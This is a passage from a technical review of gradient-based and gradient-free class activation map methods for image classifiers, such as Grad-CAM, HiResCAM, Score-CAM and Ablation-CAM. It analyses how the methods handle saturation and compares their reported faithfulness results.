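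Their experiment uses a trained network, a modified VGG-16 with the last pooling layer removed and the first fully connected layer's weights permanently set to zero for the lower 9 of the 14 rows of cells. Cells in the upper rows still depend on pixels further down, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The network reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5% on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

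Each test image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the unusable part. In one set of 100, each image joins pieces of two ImageNet photographs. Another set of 100 comes from an image generator. The table gives the norm of the map (the square root of the sum of its squared values) in the unusable part as a percentage of the norm of the whole map.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
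|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |

A uniform map would score 49, because the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM thus puts less heat in the unusable part than a uniform map would, but it clearly puts some there. A user who saw the second animal highlighted would conclude that the network had recognised both.

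Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients and did almost as badly as Grad-CAM. The fault therefore comes from applying one weight to a whole channel, not from the gradient, so a better estimate of that weight would not remove it.

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM leaves too much of the image blank. Its gradients are zero in all 9 blocked rows, so its enlarged map is blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% has no influence. The other 37% can affect the class score through cells higher up. This error comes from drawing each cell's value over the pixels directly beneath it, as all these methods do.

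### Between one weight and a weight for every cell

*SVD-Fusion CAM* describes averaging as a projection. It arranges the gradients in a matrix $G$ with one row per cell and one column per channel. Averaging each column amounts to assuming that every channel's gradients follow the same flat pattern over the grid. The method instead estimates the most important patterns from the gradients using a singular value decomposition, which writes $G$ as a sum of spatial patterns, each multiplied by one number per channel. Suppose one channel has the gradients 4, −2, 0, 0 and another has 2, −1, 0, 0. The single pattern (2, −1, 0, 0), multiplied by 2 for the first channel and 1 for the second, reproduces both exactly. Grad-CAM would reduce the two channels' gradients to flat weights of 0.5 and 0.25.

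Keeping the first $k$ patterns gives a weight for every cell. If all the patterns are kept, the method is HiResCAM. The paper proves that no other choice of $k$ patterns approximates the gradients with a smaller sum of squared differences. It also proves that Grad-CAM's flat pattern does worse than the best single pattern unless the gradients are flat. In the paper's measurements, the best single pattern accounted for only 30–35% of the sum of the squared gradients, so the flat pattern cannot have accounted for more.

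By this standard, however, HiResCAM is the best method because it reproduces the gradients without error. The proof counts against averaging, but it doesn't justify dropping patterns. The paper acknowledges that a small $k$ reduces accuracy in exchange for more concentrated maps, and it relies on experiments to justify this tradeoff.

These results use an EfficientNet-B1 on 859 brain scans with tumours and an EfficientNet-B0 on 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Lift is the share of the map's intensity inside the annotated region divided by the region's share of the image, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. Insertion and deletion scores come from 180 images per dataset. The last column combines maps from a coarse and a finer layer.

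| Measure | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | SVD, one layer | SVD, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans: lift | 1.65 | 2.02 | 2.19 | 2.31 |
| Scans: pointing game | 19.91% | 25.38% | 25.84% | 43.31% |
| Scans: insertion | 0.823 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Scans: deletion | 0.465 | 0.442 | 0.453 | 0.510 |
| Photographs: lift | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.71 |
| Photographs: pointing game | 89.01% | 91.36% | 91.15% | 94.72% |
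| Photographs: insertion | 0.837 | 0.854 | 0.838 | 0.848 |
| Photographs: deletion | 0.361 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.349 |

HiResCAM beat Grad-CAM on every measure in the table, including all four faithfulness measures. Gradient noise was evidently not bad enough here to make averaging worthwhile. Dropping patterns improved lift but did not consistently improve faithfulness over HiResCAM.

The one-layer comparison depends on the choice of target layer, though. In a standard EfficientNet, only a normalisation step and Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU, lie between the last convolution and the GAP layer. The experiments use the values before Swish, so the gradients in a channel can differ between cells only because the slope of Swish differs. With the values after Swish, the three one-layer methods would produce the same map, as the paper notes for any layer that feeds a GAP layer directly. The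 differences in the first three columns therefore probably reflect how each method treats cells that Swish suppresses, and users could avoid these differences by choosing the later layer.

The large gain in the last column comes mainly from the finer grid. A pituitary tumour covers 0.9 cells of the coarse 8 by 8 grid on average, and no weighting can place a peak accurately within one cell. The tumour covers 12.7 cells on the 30 by 30 grid, and the pointing game score for these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%.

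The finer layer helped only when the weights varied over the grid. In the paper, the same combination lowered the pointing game score on the scans from 20.49% to 18.74% with SVD-Grad-CAM, a related method that reduces each channel's gradients to one number. With a weight for every cell, the score rose from 25.84% to 43.31%. If noise were the main problem with gradients at earlier layers, averaging should have helped most there. Keeping only a few patterns also removes some noise, so the comparison doesn't rule noise out, but it suggests that the spatial information lost in the average mattered more.

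## Which problems do corrected gradients solve?

Most modifications of Grad-CAM still use gradients but process them in other ways. They combine a channel's gradients differently, average gradients over several images, add second derivatives, or clean up the weights or the finished map. Only methods that also compute gradients at points where the head is not yet saturated can correctly weight a channel whose gradient is zero. The others address noise or incomplete coverage of the object, although several papers present them as fixes for saturation.

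### Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ for photographs with several objects of one class and for objects that Grad-CAM marks only in part. Their example has three channels on a grid of 80 cells, active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 wherever a channel is active and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the parts of the object that fill few cells almost disappear from the map. The example depends on the gradients being zero in inactive cells. In a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same in every cell, so the weight doesn't depend on how many cells are active.

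Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. Writing $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient $\partial z_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, the weight is, up to a factor common to all channels,

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} u^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$$

To find the coefficients $u^k_{ij}$, Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from CAM's formula for the class score, differentiate it repeatedly and solve. They use the exponential of the logit as the score, because the second derivative of a logit computed by linear and ReLU layers is zero. The higher derivatives of the exponential are then powers of the same gradient, and where the gradient is not zero the coefficient simplifies to

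$$u^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + T_k\,g^k_{ij}}, \qquad T_k = \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, so the small channels fade much less. However, the derivation has a gap. It starts from CAM's formula, in which the score is a weighted sum of the channel means, but the method differentiates the exponential of that sum, which is not itself a weighted sum of the channel means.

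In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022), Lerma and Lucas criticise the methodology behind Grad-CAM++ and call its coefficient formula numerically unstable. They conclude that the method is "very approximately equivalent" to Grad-CAM with all negative gradients set to zero before averaging. The simplified coefficient suggests why. If $T_k g^k_{ij}$ is small compared with 2, every coefficient is close to 1/2, and rescaling the map removes this shared factor. On a network with a GAP layer and one linear layer, $T_k g^k_{ij}$ is the channel's contribution to the logit. A logit of 15 spread over ResNet-50's 2,048 channels averages 0.007 per channel, so most coefficients should be close to 1/2. The equivalence fails in the three-channel example, where $T_k g^k_{ij}$ is 15, 4 and 2 in the active cells. It is an approximation for typical networks, and Lerma and Lucas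 suggest comparing the two methods on more datasets and networks.

LayerCAM (2021) also drops negative gradients, but it keeps a separate weight for every cell. Cai gives its map as

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k}\right) \odot A^k\right)$$

This method is HiResCAM with an extra ReLU on the gradients. Eshghi and colleagues explain that the separate weights are meant to recover fine detail from earlier layers. Like Grad-CAM++, the method takes about as long to run as Grad-CAM.

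LayerCAM can also be used to check the equivalence, because when the target layer comes directly before a GAP layer, all gradients in a channel are equal and LayerCAM is exactly Grad-CAM with positive gradients. In Cai's tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the Average Drop of Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM (which Cai lists under the name of an identical variant) differed by at most 0.03 points on each of four ResNets. On ResNet-18, the two scored 19.86% and 19.84%, compared with 18.73% for ordinary Grad-CAM. Their maps still differ slightly in total brightness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM when they removed the restriction to positive gradients, so the restriction seems to matter more than the coefficients.

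Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM cover objects more fully than Grad-CAM partly because they keep only positive gradients, which discards evidence that would help distinguish the classes. Suppose that, in a cell showing a dog, one channel adds 1 to the logit of a flower class and another subtracts 3. Grad-CAM gives the cell −2, which the final ReLU turns into 0. With positive gradients only, the cell gets 1 and may end up bright. Cai shows this with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer. For "yellow lady's slipper", the class to which ResNet-18 assigns the lowest probability, Grad-CAM highlights essentially nothing, while Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM still highlight the animals.

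LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ cannot recover a channel whose gradients are zero. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies each gradient by a coefficient, so both products are zero. The higher derivatives in Grad-CAM++ add no information because they are powers of the same gradient. In the earlier example of two channels with the same evidence, $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$ at $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, both methods return a blank map, as do XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM.

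### Averaging over noisy copies

Smooth Grad-CAM++ (2019) adds random noise to the image several times, averages the gradients over the $n$ noisy copies and uses the result in the formula of Grad-CAM++:

$$\bar{g}^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\bigg|_{x + \varepsilon_s}, \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image helps when gradients jump between similar images, because the jumps partly cancel. It helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the head out of the flat region. In the two-channel example, $a_1 + a_2$ is 2, and the gradient becomes nonzero once the sum falls below 1. If the noise in the image gives that sum a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens in about 2.3% of the copies. The average gradient is then 0.023, although each channel should get 0.5. Stronger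 noise would raise the average but make the copies look less like photographs.

The method has performed badly in tests. Buono and colleagues measured an insertion score of 0.44 on VGG-16, against 0.58 for unsmoothed Grad-CAM++ and 0.60 for Grad-CAM. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) also found lower insertion and worse deletion than for Grad-CAM on both convolutional networks they tested with ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, Buono and colleagues saw insertion fall from 0.84 to 0.74 with smoothing. Averaging the gradients can hardly explain that drop, because the logit's gradient at the layer before GAP is the same for every noisy copy. The drop may have occurred because the software also took the activations from the noisy copies.

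### Averaging along a path

A better way to reach the unsaturated region is to start from a baseline in which the evidence is absent and move towards the actual image. Integrated Gradients, a method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, does this for pixels. Applied to channels, it credits channel $k$ with

$$C_k = \sum_{i,j} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\bigg|_{A(t)} \frac{dA^k_{ij}(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

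where $A(0)$ holds the activations for the baseline and $A(1)$ those for the image. By the chain rule, the credits of all channels add up to the difference between the two logits.

If both activations in the two-channel example rise together from 0 to 1, so that $a_1 = a_2 = t$, their sum reaches 1 at $t = 0.5$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so each channel receives 0.5, and the two add up to the whole logit of 1.

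The answer depends on the baseline. If both activations start at 0.5, their sum is already 1, so the gradient is zero along the whole path and both channels get zero weight. That is correct relative to this baseline, because the logit is 1 at both ends of the path. But someone who wants to know why the network recognised a cat would get a blank map.

The credit each channel receives also depends on the path. If the first channel rises to 1 before the second begins to rise, the first receives all the credit and the second none. This matters in practice because the methods below interpolate between images, not activations. As a photograph brightens from black, the channel for ears may well respond earlier than the channel for whiskers and would then receive more credit, even though either channel is enough for "cat".

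Integrated Grad-CAM (2021) uses a straight path from a single constant baseline image. RSI Grad-CAM (2022) multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the channel's activation since the previous step. RSI stands for Riemann–Stieltjes integral, which has this form. Both methods need a forward and a backward pass for every step.

Buono and colleagues object to a single baseline because it underestimates any feature that resembles the baseline. A channel that is as active for a black image as for the photograph, for instance, receives no credit on a path along which its activation doesn't change. Their method, Expected Grad-CAM, therefore draws many baselines $x'$ from a set of reference images and picks a random point $t$ on each path:

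$$\alpha_k^c = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \kappa\; f^k_{ij}(x - x')\; \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\bigg|_{x' + t(x - x')}\right]$$

Here $f^k_{ij}(x-x')$ is the target layer's activation for the difference between the two images, and $\kappa$ is a smoothing factor. In a nonlinear network, this activation is not the difference between the two images' activations, so the formula as printed doesn't guarantee that the credits add up to the change in the logit. With random baselines, the comparison is with a typical image instead of an empty one, so a channel that is equally active in most photographs gets little credit.

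Like LIFT-CAM, Expected Grad-CAM counts the activations twice, because it multiplies them by weights that already include them. Suppose the activations in the two-channel example are 3 and 1. On a straight path from zero, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 after that, so the channels contribute 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 3 to 1. If these contributions are used as weights and multiplied by the activations, the results are 2.25 and 0.25, a ratio of 9 to 1. Using only the average gradient as the weight, 0.25 for both channels, would have kept the correct ratio of 3 to 1.

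### How well the averaging methods work

Buono and colleagues compared these methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The running times come from a separate test on VGG-16 with small images.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Running time (Grad-CAM = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 1 |
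| LayerCAM | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 20 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 19 |

As in the comparison with Ablation-CAM, correcting saturation should help on VGG-16 and make no difference on ResNet-50. The insertion scores of Integrated and Expected Grad-CAM roughly follow this pattern. But Integrated Grad-CAM gained only 0.01 on VGG-16. XGrad-CAM gained more, scoring 0.62, even though it uses ordinary gradients and cannot recover one that is zero. Expected Grad-CAM gained 0.05 in insertion and nothing in deletion.

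The localisation results show more clearly that correcting saturation does not explain all of the improvement. The share of the highest-ranked pixels that lay on the object rose from 0.24 with Grad-CAM to 0.42 with Expected Grad-CAM on VGG-16, from 0.07 to 0.23 on AlexNet, and from 0.11 to 0.18 on ResNet-50. On ResNet-50 the gradients are constant, so the improvement must come from other parts of the formula, most likely the extra activation factor, which favours strongly active channels. This factor presumably explains some of the gain on the other two networks as well.

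Buono and colleagues also present individual photographs, including those of a letter opener and a yawl, as examples of saturation. The four patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest missed the relevant parts of the image, and inserting them produced little confidence. The maps were therefore poor, but we can't tell whether saturation was the cause without the gradients or the effects of removing channels.

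Some of their other comparisons look unreliable. In a table of eight measures on VGG-16, the results for Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM agree to two decimals in seven columns, which is hard to explain except as a copying error. Both methods, along with HiResCAM, also have a maximum sensitivity of exactly 1.00. Maximum sensitivity is how much the map changes, relative to the original map, after a tiny change to the image, and it equals 1 when the second map is blank. Buono and colleagues excluded the same three methods from another stability test because they produced blank maps. A tiny change to the image is unlikely to erase a HiResCAM map, so the software probably failed.

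### Using curvature

Cai's ShapleyCAM tries to correct the gradient without visiting other images. It adds the second-order term to the Taylor expansion of the target score $U$ around the actual activations:

$$U(A + \Delta) \approx U(A) + \nabla U^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each activation changes. Cai again treats the grid positions as players and derives their Shapley values for this approximation. The result has the same form as before, except that the corrected gradient

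$$W = \nabla U - \tfrac{1}{2} H A$$

takes the place of $\nabla U$. ShapleyCAM averages $W$ over the cells of each channel to get the channel's weight, just as Grad-CAM averages the gradient.

For a quadratic function, $W$ is the gradient at $A/2$, halfway between zero and the actual activations. For example, if $U = a^2$ and $a = 2$, the slope is 4, so slope times activation gives 8, twice the true contribution of 4. The second derivative is 2, so $W = 4 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2 = 2$, and multiplying by the activation gives the correct 4. The method approximates a path integral from zero activations to $A$ by using derivatives at $A$ to estimate the gradient at the midpoint. It requires only the product $HA$, not the full Hessian, so it takes one extra backward pass. On ResNet-50, Cai's run over the ImageNet validation set took 40 minutes, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM.

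The estimate is zero at a flat point. In the two-channel example, both the slopes and the second derivatives are zero at $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, so $W$ is 0 for both channels and the map stays blank. In VGG-16, the head consists of pooling, linear layers and ReLUs, so if the target score is the logit, the Hessian is zero except exactly at a switching point, and ShapleyCAM reduces to Grad-CAM. Cai uses ReST as the target score, and its softmax term adds curvature, but that curvature reaches a channel only through the gradients of the logits. If a channel's gradient is zero for every class, its second-order correction is zero too.

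Correcting the gradient for curvature can help a little when saturation is smooth, but it helps less as saturation gets worse. Suppose a channel feeds a sigmoid, $y = \sigma(a)$, and is active at $a = 5$. Removing it lowers the output from 0.993 to 0.5, so its contribution is 0.493. Slope times activation gives 0.033, and the second-order estimate gives 0.115, still less than a quarter of the true value. At $a = 10$, the second-order estimate is only 0.003, although the true contribution is slightly larger than at $a = 5$.

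Cai tested ShapleyCAM on eight convolutional networks and four sizes of Swin Transformer, using six measures. One of them, ADCC, combines Average Drop, the map's total brightness, and how similar the map remains when the network's input is limited to the highlighted regions. With the usual target layer, ShapleyCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on ADCC for all twelve networks, but only by 0.05 to 0.15 points on a scale of 100. On ResNet-50, ADCC rose from 78.64 to 78.77, while Average Drop was 0.01 points worse. One would expect such small gains from heads whose only curvature comes from the softmax.

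The differences were much larger when Cai moved the target layer of the Swin Transformers to the first normalisation step of the last block, which puts attention and smooth activation functions into the head.

| Network | Average Drop: Grad-CAM | ShapleyCAM | Random weights | ADCC: Grad-CAM | ShapleyCAM | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 85.97 | 74.69 | 70.38 | 28.99 | 40.63 | 46.54 |
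| Swin-S | 82.00 | 64.84 | 66.28 | 35.16 | 49.03 | 49.21 |
| Swin-B | 87.08 | 64.81 | 66.78 | 27.44 | 48.44 | 48.24 |
| Swin-L | 81.60 | 72.80 | 67.07 | 34.48 | 42.82 | 48.09 |

Grad-CAM did worse here than random channel weights on every network. ShapleyCAM, which adds curvature, removed most of that deficit on Swin-S and Swin-B, but only reached about the level of random weights. Its maps were also considerably brighter than Grad-CAM's, which by itself lowers Average Drop. Cai suspects that no polynomial approximates attention well. Whatever the reason, the gradient at this layer poorly describes the head as a whole, even with the second derivative added.

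### Clustering the channels

*CF-CAM* tries to repair weak or noisy gradients with information from similar channels. It first ranks the channels by overall strength and leaves the gradients of the strongest quarter alone. It then groups the rest by the similarity of their activation patterns, using a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN, and discards channels that belong to no group. Within a group, it smooths the gradients across channels at each grid position and averages the smoothed gradients over the grid. A softmax finally turns the averages $\tilde{\alpha}_k$ into weights, roughly

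$$\omega_k = \frac{e^{\tilde{\alpha}_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde{\alpha}_j}}$$

The paper applies the softmax twice to the grouped channels. The method needs no extra passes through the network, but it must compare the grouped channels in pairs. The weaker three quarters of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels require about 1.2 million comparisons.

*CF-CAM* states that grouping compensates for saturation because unsaturated channels in a group supply the missing signal. This fails in the two-channel example, where both gradients vanish together, so their average is also zero. Grouping helps only if a similar channel also reaches the logit by another route that is still active.

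One passage in the paper says that all channels in a group receive identical weights, but the formulas give each channel its own. The smoothing also runs along each group's list of channels, whose order is arbitrary, so renumbering the channels could change the map.

The softmax may matter more than the grouping, because it gives every remaining channel a positive weight, including those with zero or negative gradients. For example, average gradients of 0.5, 0 and −0.25 become weights of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. Saturated channels therefore reappear in the map, but so do irrelevant ones, and evidence against the class counts as evidence for it. Gradients in real networks are usually much smaller. On a 7 by 7 grid before a GAP layer, a learned weight of 0.05 gives a gradient of about 0.001, and at that scale the softmax makes all the weights almost equal.

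*CF-CAM* reports better faithfulness and robustness than competing methods on a set of 662 chest X-rays, a tenth of which formed the test set. The target layer was the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. No hidden layers follow it, so the experiment could not have shown that the method repairs saturated hidden units in the head.

### Combining two maps

*Fusion-CAM* leaves the channel weights as they are and combines the finished Grad-CAM map with a map from Score-CAM, which uses no gradients. It sets the lowest values of the Grad-CAM map to zero to remove background noise. It then weights each map $L$ by how much the regions it highlights raise the class probability above that of a black image $I_b$:

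$$\beta = f_c(L \circ I) - f_c(I_b)$$

The weighted sum of the two maps forms an intermediate map. The last step fuses this map with the Score-CAM map, each multiplied by its own $\beta$. If the two have the values $L_1$ and $L_2$ at a pixel, the result is

$$S \max(L_1, L_2) + (1-S)\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad S = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$$

The paper presents this as reinforcement where the maps agree and a compromise where they don't. The expression simplifies to the larger value minus half the squared difference, so the compromise leans heavily towards the brighter map. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.72, while their average is 0.6. Fusion-CAM's maps therefore tend to cover more of the image.

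The thresholding can only remove heat, so it cannot restore a channel that Grad-CAM has lost. If saturation leaves a gap in the Grad-CAM map, Score-CAM has to fill it. Like Score-CAM, the method also needs one forward pass per channel.

*Fusion-CAM* reports improvements on Average Drop, Average Increase, insertion and deletion, using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC and 1,000 images of plant diseases. The main results come from ResNet-50. Average Drop and Average Increase scores are better when the probability stays high with only the highlighted regions visible, which $\beta$ already selects for. The results may show that combining two maps works better than using one, but not that saturation caused the gaps in the first map.

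### Adapting the weights to each image

Sahar and colleagues use curvature for a different purpose in ADAPT-CAM. They take a large curvature as a sign that the gradient is unreliable and reduce the channel's weight accordingly. For channel $k$ with gradients $g$ and second-order responses $h$, the reduction factor is approximately

$$r_k = \left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{Q_k}{E_k}\right)^{-p}, \qquad E_k = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^2, \qquad Q_k = \sum_{i,j} |h_{ij}|\,|A^k_{ij}|$$

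The method estimates $\lambda$ and $p$ separately for each image. It multiplies $r_k$ by the positive gradients and by a measure of how much each activation stands out from its neighbours, then sums the products over the grid. It ranks the channels by these sums and reduces the weights of the lower-ranked ones. Like ShapleyCAM, it needs one more backward pass than Grad-CAM.

ADAPT-CAM gives a channel without positive gradients a weight of zero, so it too loses fully saturated channels. It can also underweight a partly saturated channel more than Grad-CAM does. Suppose two channels, with activations of 5 and 1, feed separate sigmoids whose outputs add up to the score. The first contributes more, 0.49 against 0.23, but its slope is about 30 times smaller. The first channel's ratio $Q_k/E_k$ is over 300 times larger, so ADAPT-CAM reduces its weight further, whereas ShapleyCAM's correction would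 have raised it. ADAPT-CAM may filter out unstable gradients well, but for smooth saturation it moves the weights in the wrong direction.

Sahar and colleagues report large improvements in Average Drop and much smaller ones in insertion. With DenseNet-121 on a set of 500 ImageNet photographs, their method had an Average Drop of 16.8%, compared with 52.8% for Grad-CAM and 38.9% for Grad-CAM++. Its insertion score was 0.582, compared with 0.578 for Grad-CAM++, a difference well within the standard error of 0.012. Brighter maps could account for much of the improvement in Average Drop.

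They also removed one component at a time, testing each variant on DenseNet-121 with 250 photographs. Removing the curvature term lowered insertion from 0.674 to 0.624 and worsened deletion from 0.106 to 0.162, the largest losses of any variant on these two measures, so the term clearly matters to this method. But the complete method scored 0.674 on insertion here and 0.582 in the main test on the same network. The choice of photographs can't explain a gap that large, so the two experiments probably differ in some unreported way.

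The gains on vision transformers are harder to interpret. On ViT-B/16, the deletion score improved from 0.585 with Grad-CAM to 0.352. Sahar and colleagues say they took the patch tokens from the output of the final block. In a standard ViT-B/16 the gradients there are zero, as explained earlier, so both methods should return blank maps. Either the classifier also used the patch tokens or the target layer was an earlier one. Without knowing which, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better weights.

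## Do channel weights obtained without gradients give better maps?

A method can weight channels without gradients by changing the image or the channels, running the network again and recording how the class score changes. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are the best-known examples, and both did better than Grad-CAM in the papers that introduced them, but later comparisons don't show a general advantage. Ablation-CAM can miss the same saturated channels as Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM is largest in a test that closely resembles the way it chooses weights.

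### Two ways to measure a channel's effect

Score-CAM weights channels with the masking test described earlier, which multiplies the image by each enlarged and rescaled channel and runs the network on the result. Let $f_c$ be the class score, $X$ the image, $H^k$ the mask made from channel $k$ and $X_b$ a baseline image of zeros. The increase in score and the channel weight are

$$S_k = f_c(X \circ H^k) - f_c(X_b), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

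This softmax runs across the channels, not the classes. The map is again the weighted sum of the channels, followed by a ReLU.

The softmax has side effects that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. It cancels the baseline, because subtracting the same number from every $S_k$ leaves the weights unchanged. It also makes every weight positive. If the channels come after a ReLU, the final ReLU therefore has no effect, and a channel that is evidence against the class cannot lower the value of any cell.

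How much the weights differ depends on whether the scores are probabilities or logits. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the smallest, and the map is close to a plain average of the channels. With logits, a channel that scores 5 higher than another gets a weight about 148 times as large. Wang and colleagues recommend probabilities because the size of a logit is hard to compare between separate passes. In an example with a dog and a cat, the logit version highlights both animals for "tiger cat", while the probability version separates them. Weights that differ by less than a factor of three are unlikely to separate the animals so clearly, so Wang and colleagues may have made the published maps using the probabilities directly as weights, without the second softmax.

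Ablation-CAM leaves the image alone and sets one channel at a time to zero inside the network. If $z_c^{(k)}$ is the class score without channel $k$, the weight is the fraction of the score that was lost:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{z_c - z_c^{(k)}}{z_c}$$

If the score falls from 10 to 8, the weight is 0.2. If the score rises, the weight is negative, so unlike Score-CAM the method can represent evidence against the class. Dividing by the logit $z_c$ scales all the weights equally, so it has no effect once the map is rescaled, provided $z_c$ is positive. If $z_c$ is negative, the division reverses the sign of every weight.

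### Channels that carry the same evidence

In the earlier example of saturation, two channels feed one hidden unit:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2), \qquad a_1 = a_2 = 1$$

Both gradients are 0, and removing either channel alone leaves the logit at 1. Ablation-CAM therefore gives both channels a weight of 0, and its map is blank, like Grad-CAM's.

Desai and Ramaswamy nevertheless argue that Ablation-CAM is immune to saturation, and *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim. This is true in the earlier example with a single saturated channel, which gets a weight of 1 because removing it lowers the logit from 1 to 0, but it is false when another channel can keep the logit from falling.

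Keeping one channel and removing the other has the opposite result. Either channel alone gives a logit of 1, compared with 0 for neither, so both get a measured effect of 1. This is an idealised version of Score-CAM. The real method masks the image and lets every channel respond to what remains. Score-CAM's softmax turns the two effects into weights of 0.5 each, which happens to be the right split. But adding a third channel that has no effect on the logit changes the weights to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the irrelevant channel gets more than a third as much weight as either of the others.

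Removing a channel measures what it adds when all the others are present, and keeping only that channel measures what it adds when all the others are absent. If ten channels carry the same evidence and any one is enough, removal gives each of them 0 and keeping only one gives each of them 1, although together they account for a logit of 1. The errors are reversed when a score needs several channels at once. Both errors come from testing channels one at a time, not from using gradients.

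Testing channels in groups would reveal the redundancy, but there are far too many groups to test them all. The problem seems small for VGG-16 on ImageNet, because ablation weights nearly matched Jung and Oh's estimates of the Shapley values.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For the last row of the table, they used 500 photographs, each with a single annotated object that covered no more than half of the image.

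| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (higher is better) | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

Score-CAM scored best on every measure, but its margins varied widely. Its Average Drop was a third lower than Grad-CAM's, while its insertion score was only 8% higher. Score-CAM chooses its weights with much the same masking operation that Average Drop uses to test the finished map. A channel that preserves the network's confidence by itself gets a larger weight, so the method partly optimises the quantity that the test measures. Both also use darkened photographs, which are unusual inputs for the network.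 If the network responds to them abnormally, the weights can reflect that response and lower the Average Drop.

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they are less closely tied to Score-CAM's method. Score-CAM's small improvements on these scores are therefore better evidence that it ranked pixels more faithfully on this network. They don't show that avoiding saturation caused the improvement, because Score-CAM also differs from Grad-CAM in using only positive weights.

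Desai and Ramaswamy asked people to compare Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM maps for 250 images. Ablation-CAM scored 130.8, Grad-CAM 62.8 and "same" 56.4. These scores add up to 250, so they are probably counts of images averaged over participants. If so, participants preferred the Ablation-CAM map for just over half of the images and the Grad-CAM map for about a quarter. People can judge whether a heatmap covers the object, but not whether the network used that part of the image.

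### The cost of extra passes

Score-CAM needs a full forward pass for every channel, or 512 passes for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Ablation-CAM also tests every channel, but only the head has to run again because the earlier layers don't change. If the head is a GAP layer and one linear layer, the drop in the class score from removing a channel is its learned weight times its mean activation, so no extra pass is needed.

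Measurements of how much slower Score-CAM is than Grad-CAM vary widely. In November 2026, *SVD-Fusion CAM* reported 916 milliseconds per image for Grad-CAM and 7,496 for Score-CAM, a factor of 8, using an EfficientNet-B1 on an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor. Byun and Lee (2022), in *Recipro-CAM*, measured 16.0 and 2,039.7 milliseconds, a factor of 127. Score-CAM took longer in the first test, but the ratio was smaller because Grad-CAM was also far slower there. In both tests, Score-CAM took seconds per image, which is tolerable for one photograph but not for a whole dataset.

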